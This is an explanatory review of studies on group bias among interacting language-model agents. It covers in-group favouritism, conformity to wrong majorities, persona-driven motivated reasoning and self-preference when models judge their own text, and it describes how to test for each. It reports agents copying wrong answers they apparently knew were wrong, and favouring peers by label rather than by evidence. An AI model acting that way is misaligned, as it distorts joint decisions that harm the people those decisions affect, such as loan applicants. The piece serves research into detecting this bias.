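# Group Bias Among Interacting AI Agents and Its Effect on Joint Decisions

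## How groups of AI agents decide, and where bias can enter

Group bias among AI agents is the tendency of one agent to treat another better, or accept its claims more readily, because they share a label irrelevant to the task. The label can be a team colour, the name of a model family, or a persona, which is a description of a person the agent is told to act as. Researchers have found such bias in agents that run on language models, mostly in experiments from 2025 and 2026. It matters when several agents make a decision together, because the outcome may depend on which agent makes a claim as well as on whether the claim is true.

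A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that has a role and acts over several steps, often with a memory and with tools such as a calculator or a database search. In a multi-agent system, the output of one agent becomes the input of another. A joint decision is a single outcome that results from several outputs.

Suppose a bank uses five agents to review a bakery owner's loan application. One agent checks the owner's income, one reads the credit history, one works out whether the owner can afford the payments, one looks for fraud, and one applies the bank's lending rules. Two departments built the agents, so the income, credit and affordability agents are labelled Team Blue, and the fraud and rules agents Team Green. The labels are unrelated to competence. The owner earns $4,000 a month and would owe $1,800 a month on all debts,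 or 45% of income. The bank's limit is 40%, so the correct decision is to reject the application.

### Four ways to reach a joint decision

The simplest method is a vote. Each agent reads the file and returns "approve" or "reject", and ordinary code counts the answers. If each of the five agents is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time (0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.942). But if the three Blue agents see one another's votes and two of them always copy the third, those three always form a majority, and the Green votes cannot change the result. The team is then right 80% of the time, no better than a single agent. Agents that run on the same model will often share mistakes anyway, so a real team would gain less from voting than the 94% figure suggests, even without group bias.

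In a debate, each agent gives an answer with reasons, reads what the others wrote, and may revise. This goes on for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree. Debate is useful because one agent may have noticed something the others missed, as the fraud agent might in a team of five. But every round also shows each agent who holds which view. A team that starts three to two for rejection can finish unanimous for approval, and the final tally doesn't show whether agents changed their answers because of an argument or a group label. Anyone looking into this needs the first-round answers, which the operator may not have kept.

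In a sequential hand-off, no votes are counted. The income agent writes a summary, the credit agent adds to it, and each later agent does the same until the last one issues the decision. An early mistake can therefore carry through to the end. If the income agent treats a one-off insurance payout of $12,000 as regular earnings, monthly income appears to be $5,000, the debts fall to 36% of it, and the application passes. A later agent has to go back to the tax return to catch the error, and a Blue agent that rechecks Green summaries but accepts Blue ones will miss it if the income agent is Blue.

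In the last method, one agent hears from the others and then decides alone. If that agent is biased, so is the bank's decision, whatever the other four are like, whereas in a vote it would have only one vote in five. The deciding agent also reads all the reports together, usually with the senders' names attached, so it can weigh them by sender. Working systems often mix these methods, for instance in a debate that ends in a vote, or a hand-off in which one step is a small debate.

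### Where a peer's identity reaches an agent

An agent can distinguish its in-group from an out-group only if it knows its own group and its peer's. The agent's own group commonly appears in the system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator places before everything else ("You are part of Team Blue"). The peer's group can come from the peer's name, such as "green-fraud-2", or from a message header that lists the sender, its team and perhaps the model behind it. The experiments in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) used only a one-sentence statement of membership in the system prompt and a group label beside each peer's answer.

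Bias can also enter through memory, where it is less visible. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a stable profile fixes an agent's identity and role, while a memory module stores observations and the agent's reflections for later use. After a slow case, the affordability agent might store the note "Green's fraud check held up the file for nothing". Weeks later, it might retrieve that note while assessing a different application and treat it as a fact about Green.

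Knowing which agent sent a message is sometimes useful. If the Green fraud agent raised false alarms on thirty of the last hundred files, it makes sense to give its alarms less weight, and a rule that hid all identities from all agents would prevent this. Identity also shows expertise, and the rules agent should give weight to the fraud agent's views on fraud. Bias enters when agents assign weight by colour.

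### Favouritism, conformity and motivated reasoning

In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, or believing them more, without a task-related reason. Conformity means giving up one's own answer for that of one's peers. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion suits an identity or preference rather than by its quality.

All of them can produce the same wrong approval. Working alone, the affordability agent finds 45% and rejects, but it approves after reading four messages in favour of approval. A tester can find the cause by rerunning the case with identically worded messages and changing only the labels. The agent is conforming if it approves whether the messages are labelled Blue or Green, and showing favouritism if it approves only when they are labelled Blue.

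An agent can engage in motivated reasoning even without peers. For example, an agent that receives no messages from others might have the persona of a champion of small businesses. Its file contains two unaudited statements of equal quality, one showing a strong December and the other a poor January. If the agent accepts the December figures but dismisses the January ones as unaudited, it has applied two standards, probably because of its persona. Reversing the figures, so that January is strong and December poor, would test this by showing whether the agent now dismisses the December figures as unaudited and accepts the January ones.

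Group favouritism is easy to confuse with other behaviour. If the Blue agents happen to agree with one another and the Green agents are split, an agent that simply conforms to the larger bloc will look loyal to Blue. When a Green majority pushes the wrong answer and a Blue agent rejects it, the agent looks careful, but it may have rejected the answer because of its Green label, without checking it. Soffer and colleagues stress this possibility in interpreting their own results. Some behaviour also fits two categories at once. An agent that looks for flaws in every Green document but accepts Blue ones unchecked is showing favouritism through motivated reasoning.

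[Correction: the last sentence above should end at "by way of motivated reasoning". The clause after it is a drafting slip and should be deleted.]

Changing an answer because peers disagree can be reasonable. For example, a person has good reason to redo a calculation when four competent colleagues reach a different figure. To account for this, experimenters deliberately have the peers give wrong answers. Soffer and colleagues count a change as conformity only when a model drops the answer it gave alone and adopts the specific wrong answer its peers endorse.

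### The human experiments that the tests copy

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist, wanted to know how little it takes for people to favour their own group. In experiments reported in 1970 and, with colleagues, in 1971, boys of 14 and 15 estimated the number of dots on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately that his answers had placed him in a particular group, but they had actually assigned the groups at random. A group defined only by an arbitrary label, with no shared history or interest, is called a minimal group.

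Each boy then divided rewards between two anonymous others and, according to Lumen Learning, could never give any to himself. He picked one column from a matrix of payoffs, which might run from 7 points for the in-group boy and 1 for the out-group boy, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. Picking 7 and 1 puts the in-group boy ahead but gives him 12 fewer points than picking 19 and 25. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that the boys consistently favoured their own group even when this meant giving up the largest joint total. It also describes a 2025 study that found favouritism, in varying strength, in all 20 countries it covered.

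Solomon Asch's experiments are the standard test of conformity. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a version in which a student sat with a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the group in 36.8% of these trials, though about a quarter of them never did. A single opponent had almost no effect. Subjects erred 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little.

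In Asch's conformity experiments, people with a single truthful partner made a quarter as many errors. Soffer and colleagues, citing Asch's 1951 report, give a steeper fall, from about 32% to 5.5%. Franzen and Mader replicated the basic result with 210 people in *The power of social influence*, finding an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers.

Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, added group membership to Asch's design. According to InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, fifty psychology students each took part alongside three confederates, whom the experimenters introduced as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history. Half the students answered aloud and half in writing, and the confederates gave wrong answers on nine trials. Students who answered aloud conformed to the in-group on an average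 of 5.23 of those trials (58%) and to the out-group on 0.75 (8%). Among students who answered in writing, the averages were 3.00 and 2.33, which did not differ significantly.

Soffer and colleagues compare the 58% and 8% conformity rates with 32%, which they treat as a neutral baseline. But the 32% is the average over all four conditions (138 conforming answers out of 432), and the design had no condition without groups. The gap between 58% and 8% is still valid, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of it comes from attraction to the in-group and how much from resistance to the out-group.

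Repeating a human experiment on a model does not show that the model's behaviour has the same cause as people's. Even among people, the same behaviour has several causes. Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, point out that some of Asch's subjects went along with the group to avoid looking foolish, while others decided that so many people could not be wrong. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, distinguishes conforming for approval from trusting group members as a source of information about the world. The Abrams result was strong in public and weak in private, which suggests that the desire for approval contributed a good deal to it.

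It is hard to see what approval would mean for the models that Soffer and colleagues tested, since each model replied after receiving seven answers and the peers never read its reply. This setup is closer to the written condition, where Abrams and colleagues found no significant difference, yet the labels still shifted the models' answers. Wang and colleagues attribute group bias in agents to patterns that models learn from human text. That is plausible, but a model might also reproduce Tajfel's result because its training text describes his experiments, and researchers cannot distinguish these two explanations with an allocation test alone.

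Models also respond to an ally differently than people do. One truthful partner made Asch's students conform much less, but when Soffer and colleagues had one peer from the majority's own group give the correct answer, the models conformed about as much as before. A bank that adds a lone dissenter to its team of loan agents would therefore have to test whether the dissenter makes any difference to the other agents.

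## Testing whether agents favour their own group, and why

The usual test for in-group favouritism in agents is a simplified form of Tajfel's experiment. The tester sorts the agents into groups at random, gives each group an arbitrary name, and asks each agent to divide points between two peers, one from its own group and one from the other. The agent's favouritism score is the points it gives the in-group peer minus the points it gives the out-group peer, so a negative score means it favoured the out-group.

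Suppose the affordability agent, a member of the bank's Team Blue, has ten points to divide between the credit agent (Blue) and the fraud agent (Green). It gives them 8 and 2, so its favouritism is 6. The team labels may not account for all of this, since the prompt may have listed the credit agent first, or the model may rate credit work above fraud work. The tester asks again in a fresh session, with the team labels removed and everything else unchanged. If the agent gives 6 and 4, it favours the credit agent by 2 points even without labels, and the other 4 points are the label effect, the part of the favouritism that the labels account for.

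Next, the tester lets the team work together for a while, then repeats the question with the team names restored and a log of how the agents have treated one another. If the agent now gives 9 and 1, its favouritism is 8, and the 2-point increase over its score with team names but no log is the history effect.

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models for group bias in about 4,400 small societies. The standard society had eight agents, called A1 to A8, in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold or Circle and Square. Chen reshuffled the group names for every society so that none could carry a meaning. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other. Each agent's log recorded the allocations that involved it, along with the group names, and held about thirty entries by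 the end. The agent then made a series of decisions, each in a separate call with no memory of the others. The decisions came in matched pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent could see its log or whether it could see the group names.

Agents in one society share a history, so their answers are not independent. Chen therefore reduced each society to one value and compared four to eight societies per condition. By this standard, 800 answers from a single team of eight agents would count as one data point.

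### Letting the agent keep points

According to Chen, every published minimal-group test of language models has followed Tajfel in letting the divider keep nothing. In Chen's costless version, the prompt tells the agent that it receives nothing either way. The costly version is identical except that the agent may keep points, so every point it gives away is a point it loses. The two versions give very different pictures of the same models, as these averages show (in points out of 10):

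| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
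| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On GPT-4.1-mini, the costless version alone suggests that the label accounts for nearly all of the effect and history for almost none. In the costly version, where the agent can keep points, the label effect is 1.84 and the history effect is twice as large. The pattern was similar across most of the 15 OpenAI models. Twelve had a costless label effect above 3 points, and in all twelve it was smaller in the costly version, with the median falling from about 6 to about 2. The costly history effect was positive in 13 models and reached roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11.

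Chen explains the tiny history effects in the costless condition as a ceiling, saying that the label effect left little room for history to add more. This is clearly right for Terra, where the label effect of 9.57 and the history effect of 0.43 add up to exactly 10, the most the scale allows. It is less convincing for GPT-4.1-mini, where the two add up to only 6.65, so history could have added more than three further points.

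Some of the fall in the label effect occurs because the agent has fewer points to give away. In one set of trials, Chen changed the costless prompt a phrase at a time. Deleting the statement that the agent receives nothing cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to 25%. Adding the option to keep points eliminated these splits. The agent kept about four points, and the label effect dropped to about 2.6. If the agent had no other reason to lean either way, a gap of 2.6 means that it gave about 4.3 of the remaining six points to the in-group peer and 1.7 to the other, or 72% to its own side, although Chen describes the split as almost even. By the same calculation, the costless gap of 6.23 on GPT-4.1-mini corresponds to 81%, so the label effect shrinks much less as a share than in points.

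The history effect is similarly complicated, because history also makes agents more generous. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. With one, they kept at most 2.8 on every model except GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-6 Astra, so they had more to divide unequally. Generosity can't be the whole explanation, since after ten rounds GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra gave their own group every point they didn't keep. Still, anyone running this test should record the in-group share of the points given as well as the difference.

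Chen is too dismissive, at least for some joint decisions, in treating the label effect as largely an artefact of the task when agents give up nothing by favouring their group. When one agent in the bank reads all the reports and decides alone, it loses nothing by preferring a Blue report to a Green one, so the version of the test without a sacrifice is the closer match. The version with a sacrifice fits an agent that must use its own limited time or tool calls to help a peer. In less artificial settings, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed five models as they directed, helped and experimented on other models, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for another model's welfare when helping meant giving up less.

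The amount of history needed varies by model. History had its full effect on Luna and Terra after two rounds and on GPT-5.4 after five, while GPT-4.1 was still becoming more partial between ten and twenty rounds. A test that stops after two rounds could therefore pass GPT-4.1 and fail Terra, although both end up favouring their own group.

### Hiding names as well as labels

One test for lasting group bias is to let agents play under visible labels, then hide the labels and see whether the favouritism persists. It usually does, but this doesn't show whether an agent is favouring a group or an individual it recognises, because the agent still has its log, which includes each peer's group. If A3 has given the affordability agent 8 points every time, that agent can prefer A3 without seeing the word "Blue".

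Chen's remedy is an alias control, in which the agent chooses between the same two peers under new random names while the log keeps the old ones. With labels hidden and names replaced, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. With labels visible, replacing the names made no real difference on 11 models and changed favouritism by at most 1.4 points on the others. An agent therefore needs either a name or a label to connect a peer with its log.

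This changes the interpretation of earlier work, including the 500-turn simulation in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026). In Chen's account, favouritism that persisted after the labels were removed was taken for a group bias that ordinary audits miss. Chen's results with aliases suggest that much of it could be agents recognising individuals.

Group bias in the strict sense appears when the agent has to choose between strangers. Chen added two newcomers, one from each group, each with a single log entry recording that it had joined and had not yet interacted with anyone. Given ten rounds of history, GPT-4.1-mini favoured the in-group newcomer by 3.49 points, almost as much as it favoured a familiar peer. If the bank replaced its fraud agent with a better one and kept the Green label, the new agent could start with the old one's reputation.

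### Wording, refusals and famous experiments

Chen repeated the tests with four versions of the prompt: the original, one in plain prose, one in compressed "key: value" form, and one that replaced "group" with "team". When favouring a group required no sacrifice, the effect of the group label varied by 3 to 5 points between versions, and the word "team" raised GPT-5.4 and Terra to the maximum of 10. The label effect stayed small under every wording when agents had to give something up.

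The history effect was less robust. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose cut it from 3.77 to −0.10 on GPT-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on GPT-4o. So rewording the prompt removes the main finding on the model with the clearest contrast between costless and costly allocation. On nine stronger models, the history effect stayed above 2 points under every wording, and Chen makes the strong claim only for those models. Changing the random seed or lowering the sampling temperature (which makes a model's output less varied) did not change the direction of any effect, and it made no difference whether the agent divided 4 coins or 100.

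Information that has nothing to do with groups can also hide the bias. GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism fell from 6.7 to 4.0 when Chen printed each agent's accumulated wealth beside its name. Larger teams also weakened the history effect on the same model, from 5.95 points with two agents a side to 3.49 with nine, possibly because a longer log makes it harder to work out which side each agent is on. A tester should therefore use the real system's prompt, roster and team size, and also try at least one rewording of the prompt.

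Some models refuse to take part. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried a minimal-group allocation on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and reports refusal as the main result. The model's refusal rate varied between conditions and was much lower when it had a persona, whether agreeable or disagreeable. This undermines the test, which relies on the difference between answers with and without group labels. If an agent refuses half the trials with labels and none of the trials without them, the tester is comparing all of its unlabelled answers with only the labelled trials in which it was willing to choose. Testers need to count refusals separately, and a large difference in refusal rates between conditions makes the favouritism score hard to interpret.

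Bose also tested the effect of naming the experiment in the prompt. In a text version of Asch's line task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt presented the task as routine, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt called it a replication of Asch. The model sometimes identified the correct line and then gave the group's answer anyway. With strings of invented symbols instead of lines, the figure was 39.2%. Two Llama models almost never followed the majority, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Bose leaves open whether gpt-oss-120B was reproducing descriptions of Asch's subjects from its training data or treating the word "conformity" as an instruction. An allocation test is therefore safer if its prompt omits terms such as "minimal group" and "in-group" and any mention of Klee and Kandinsky.

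### Finding the cause with scripted histories

Removing famous names from the prompt does not show why an agent favours its group. The agent may be repeating what its training text says about people in groups, acting on something like an attachment to its group, or copying the behaviour in its log. These explanations predict different behaviour from an agent whose group has behaved unusually, so Chen wrote the logs of the ten rounds by hand instead of letting the agents play them.

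In one script each group favours itself. In another, everyone splits the points evenly. In a reversed script, the agent's own group favours the other group. A fourth script sets the group against the individual: groups generally favour themselves, but the in-group candidate has been stingy to this particular agent (0 to 2 points each time) and the out-group candidate generous (8 to 10). The agent then makes a costly allocation with labels hidden. Its favouritism, again in points out of 10, was as follows:

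| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
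| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After an even-handed history, favouritism was between 0.0 and 1.6 on every model. After the reversed history, it was negative on every model, and on Terra it was the same size as in the ordinary result but with the opposite sign. This reversal is good evidence against two explanations, that the models were reproducing Tajfel's findings and that they had a fixed attachment to their group, because either would have led them to favour their own group whatever the log contained.

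Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed in their group. "Conform" here covers more than giving up a correct answer because peers gave a wrong one. An allocation has no correct answer, and the agent is copying a way of treating people.

Simple repayment, where an agent only returns what it received, would explain many of the same figures. When each group favours itself, an agent has been treated generously by its own side, so it would favour that side in return. When its own side favours the other group, it has received little from its own side, so it would favour the other group. After even splits, it would favour neither. Repayment clearly has a strong effect. When an individual's record conflicted with the group norm, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, by margins ranging from 1.3 points on GPT-4o to 8.9 on Terra. Only the four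 smallest models sided with the group.

Repayment alone does not explain two of Chen's results. When the log contained only the agent's own past gifts, it showed nothing to repay, yet 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their group by 4.5 to 8.2 points. Repayment also does not explain the treatment of newcomers, who had given nobody anything. Stronger models probably act on both motives, repaying individuals whose record they can follow and applying the group's habits to everyone else.

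Visible group labels can stop a model from favouring the agent with the better record. In Chen's test with a stingy insider and a generous outsider, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o preferred the outsider when the agents were identified by name (scores of −1.6 and −1.3), but switched to the insider when Chen showed the group labels (+0.5 and +1.4). If this happened in the bank's team, a Green fraud agent would lose the benefit of its excellent record because the message header shows its team.

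### Even-handed agents and what they hide

GPT-6 Astra appeared unbiased in live play, splitting the points 5 and 5 in 590 of 592 replies, with or without labels and whether or not it could keep any points itself. But when Chen gave it a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra favoured its own group by 5.61 points, a bias that an ordinary test would miss.

Astra stayed even-handed in live play because it opened every game with an even split. Its log therefore filled with even splits, and since Astra follows its log, it kept splitting evenly. Chen checked this by separating the scripted history into Astra's own past allocations and those of others. Astra showed 0.2 points of favouritism when it saw only its own allocations and 5.0 when it saw only those of others, which is why Chen calls it a pure conformist.

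That label goes a little beyond the evidence, because repayment is harder to rule out for Astra than for the other models. The log of other agents' allocations includes what they gave Astra, so Astra could be repaying them, and it preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider by 7.5 points. In a separate trial in which the other group repeatedly attacked Astra's own, Astra changed how it treated the agents it knew but showed no favouritism toward in-group strangers. Under either interpretation, a team that mixes Astra with agents that take sides could give Astra the kind of history that makes it take sides too, and a test among even-handed agents would not reveal this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the same pattern. It split evenly in live play, favoured its own group by 5.74 points after a history in which groups favoured themselves, and favoured the other group by 5.91 points after the reverse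 history.

Claude Opus 5.5 also splits evenly in live play, but it reacts differently to the scripts. It barely favoured its own group even after a history in which everyone did so (0.83), but it followed its group in favouring outsiders (−3.23) and rewarded a generous outsider over a stingy insider (−4.02). Chen suggests that the model has a built-in reluctance to favour its own side, which limits how far it will go along with others. Repayment alone would not produce this asymmetry, since the first script also made the agent's own side generous to it. Opus 5.5 still shows group effects, and after some histories a Blue agent running on it might give Green peers more than they deserve.

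The Claude results come from only eight societies per condition and cover only arbitrary labels, and Chen did not run the most capable Claude model. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for the welfare of models from their own family than for that of other models. Opus 4.8 is an older version, and regard for welfare differs from giving points, but a model that ignores team colours may still respond to the name of its developer. If message headers in a working system show which model sent each message, the test should include that label too.

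### Does a label create an identity?

Before Chen's experiments, the natural interpretation of group bias in agents was that a label is enough to create something like a social identity, which then drives behaviour. That interpretation rested mainly on Messi Lee's September 2026 paper *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* and the allocation experiment by Wang and colleagues.

In Lee's experiment, as Chen describes it, agents belonged to arbitrary groups, had no dealings with the peers they judged, and made a single allocation that cost them nothing. They favoured their own group, and *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) cites Lee's paper as a reproduction of the minimal-group effect. The finding agrees with Chen's costless results, but it cannot support the idea that agents have a group identity, because Chen found that a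 label has a large effect on its own only when the choice is costless and there is no history. Lee also found that members of a minority showed the stronger bias. This result holds in Chen's costly version, where the history effect was 5.8 points for agents in a group of three and 4.3 for agents in the opposing group of nine.

Wang and colleagues used a design closer to Tajfel's. They created 64 agents, described each as a student at the same school, and divided them at random into two equal groups. An agent chose one of 13 columns, each of which set the payoffs of two other students. In one version, column 1 gave the first student 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gave them 12 each, and columns 8 to 13 gave the second more. For a baseline, which Chen's test gets by removing the labels, they also had agents choose between two students from the same group, where group favouritism cannot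 arise.

When both students were from the same group, the agents chose column 7 or just below it on average. When the first was from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average fell to column 4.17, which is worth roughly 15 points to the in-group student and 9 to the other. Wang and colleagues also varied how much the out-group student lost for each point the in-group student gained. The agents favoured their own group more when the other student lost less, choosing column 2.84 on average when the loss was half the gain and 4.67 when it was double.

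In another condition, Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans, and the bias disappeared. Average choices lay between columns 6.72 and 6.95 in all three versions, with no significant difference from the baseline. Wang and colleagues infer that the models also have a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only while an agent believes the other party is human. Agents again favoured their own group when Wang and colleagues tampered with their beliefs to make them doubt this. Other people can tamper with such beliefs too, but these runs leave open how agents behave under ordinary uncertainty.

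Chen's controls weaken the claim that the label alone caused the bias among Wang and colleagues' agents. The allocator had nothing to lose, so the design was likely to produce the large label effects that Chen found in such tasks. The agents also wrote reflections into a memory after each trial, and their choices drifted further toward their own group as the trials went on. An average over all the trials therefore combines the effects of label and history, and does not show how much the label contributed at the start. Wang and colleagues did not script the histories either, so it is unknown whether their agents would have reversed their preference after seeing their own group favour the other.

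Their human condition is harder to explain with Chen's account. If favouritism depended only on what an agent had seen its group do, the word "human" should not remove it. In a different task, Soffer and colleagues similarly found that models discounted wrong answers from an arbitrary rival group, but not significantly when the rival group was human. They suggest this may be because models are trained to defer to people. So the meaning of a label matters, and results with colours may not apply to labels that a model already associates with particular treatment.

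The experiments by Soffer and colleagues also show a limit to Chen's claim that a bare label does little, since a blue or green label shifted their models' answers without any history. This does not contradict Chen, because no points were at stake in these experiments, but an agent that divides points fairly may still believe its own side too readily.

Chen's most direct test of identity was to offer each agent a free move to another group after the ten rounds. No agents accepted on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, and no more than 10% did on six others. Even poor agents rarely moved to a richer group. The agents said they stayed because members of their group had supported them in return, so their refusals may not show attachment to the group itself. In other trials, when an agent's own group turned against it, its stated identification with that group became negative.

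Chen then gave the agents scripted futures in which they had moved to a new group, regardless of what they had chosen. Each agent divided points between two strangers, one with its old group's label and one with its new group's label. On 14 of the 15 models, the agents favoured the new label, on Terra by 9.8 points out of 10. The current label determined which group an agent treated as its own, and there was little sign that ten rounds with the old group had created a lasting bond.

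The agents' stated preferences did not match how they allocated points. On Terra, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, 79% to 89% of agents that had changed groups said they still preferred the old group, while they gave their points to strangers from the new one. A tester who used only a questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that these agents still favoured their old group.

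## Testing for other kinds of motivated reasoning

A fixed-evidence test can detect motivated reasoning. The tester keeps the evidence the same, changes only whose conclusion it supports, and compares the agent's ratings. Allocation tests can't detect it because they give the agent no evidence to weigh.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank's affordability agent has the persona of a campaigner for small businesses who wants banks to lower repayments in slow months. The tester invents a study of 400 cafés and bakeries, half of which had flexible repayments of this kind. In one version of the study, 8% of the businesses with flexible repayments defaulted, against 14% of the others. The other version swaps the two percentages and is otherwise identical. The agent sees one version per session and rates the quality of the study's design from 1 to 10. The tester repeats this many times, then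 does the same without a persona and with the persona of a lender who opposes flexible repayments. The average ratings might be:

| Persona | Study favours flexible repayments | Study opposes flexible repayments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 |
| Campaigner | 8 | 4 |
| Lender | 5 | 7 |

The campaigner's ratings differ by 4 points, but the model's ratings differ by 1 point without a persona, so the persona accounts for 3 points: (8 − 4) − (7 − 6) = 3. For the lender, the same calculation gives −3. A bias that reverses with the persona's interests is much better evidence of motivated reasoning than the campaigner's ratings alone.

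The agent rates the design rather than the conclusion because it may have good reason to find one conclusion more likely than the other. Those expectations can still affect the design rating, since a very surprising result is some reason to suspect a mistake. That may explain the 1-point difference without a persona, and it is why the test needs the no-persona row.

Personas can also make a model worse at reasoning in general, and the row guards against this too. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a model with the persona of a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average than one with the persona of an able-bodied person, on questions unrelated to disability. A persona that only made the agent harsher or more careless would change both ratings by about the same amount, so the subtraction would remove the effect.

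A tester can also keep the conclusion fixed and vary who presents it, as in *Truth or Tribe* (2026), where the same wrong answer came from either a similar or a dissimilar peer.

### Does the persona cause the bias?

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning in people by giving the original materials to ten models without personas. The human studies had 8,558 participants in total. In one of them, people read about a 2007 energy law and, in most conditions, about which parties supported it. Participants who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position, but those who expected to have to justify their opinion did not.

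Pate and colleagues checked whether each model's average answers rose and fell across the conditions as people's had, using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Only three of the 22 correlations were significantly positive, and the highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Another 18 comparisons were impossible because the models left too many questions unanswered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not answer enough questions in any of the four studies.

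These results contrast with *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Dash, Reymond, Spiro and Caliskan. Pate and colleagues cite it as evidence that assigned traits, such as political affiliation and gender, bias models in ways similar to motivated reasoning. Their own models had no personas, which probably explains part of the disagreement. A model without a persona has no party to be loyal to, so a warning that it will have to justify its party affiliation gives it little to respond to. Where the human results were split by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats because most models lean left, but a model can lean left without belonging to a party.

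However, Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic personas in one of the four studies, which covered fracking and carbon nanotubes. The models' answers changed but still did not match the human pattern. Pate and colleagues suggest that motivational cues may not affect even models with personas. One study is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since it measured support for a technology and not how the models rated evidence. A model could also favour conclusions that suit its persona without reproducing the human averages.

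Another of their results is closer to a fixed-evidence test. The study on tax cuts and an education bill used the same arguments for and against in every condition and changed only the information about parties and the issue's importance. Several models still rated the arguments very differently across conditions, in ways that did not follow the human ratings. Context clearly affected these models, but a motive should push ratings in a predictable direction. A tester who saw only that the ratings had changed could easily mistake this instability for bias.

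*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence for the role of personas. Models with a neutral persona generally endorsed few messages that used persuasion techniques, while partisan personas made their endorsements much more polarised. But a partisan character would be expected to endorse its party's messages, so these endorsements don't show that the model had misjudged the evidence.

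The user's identity may also affect which evidence an agent selects. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six models a memory stating that the user was a Republican, and the first three sources they cited shifted to the right. The shift was equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. It was significant on its own for only two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. These agents were selecting evidence to suit the user's identity rather than their own, so a tester should keep the user's identity fixed when varying the agent's.

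### Models judging their own text

An agent may also favour a conclusion because the agent wrote it. If the bank uses the same model to draft credit reports and to check them, the checker may be too lenient.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to choose the better of two news summaries. All three favoured their own summaries over those by people and by the other models. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it rose as their recognition improved, which suggests that models prefer their text because they recognise it.

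A judge can prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore used tasks with known answers and counted self-preference as harmful only when the judge chose its own wrong answer. Much of the self-preference in stronger models was justified.

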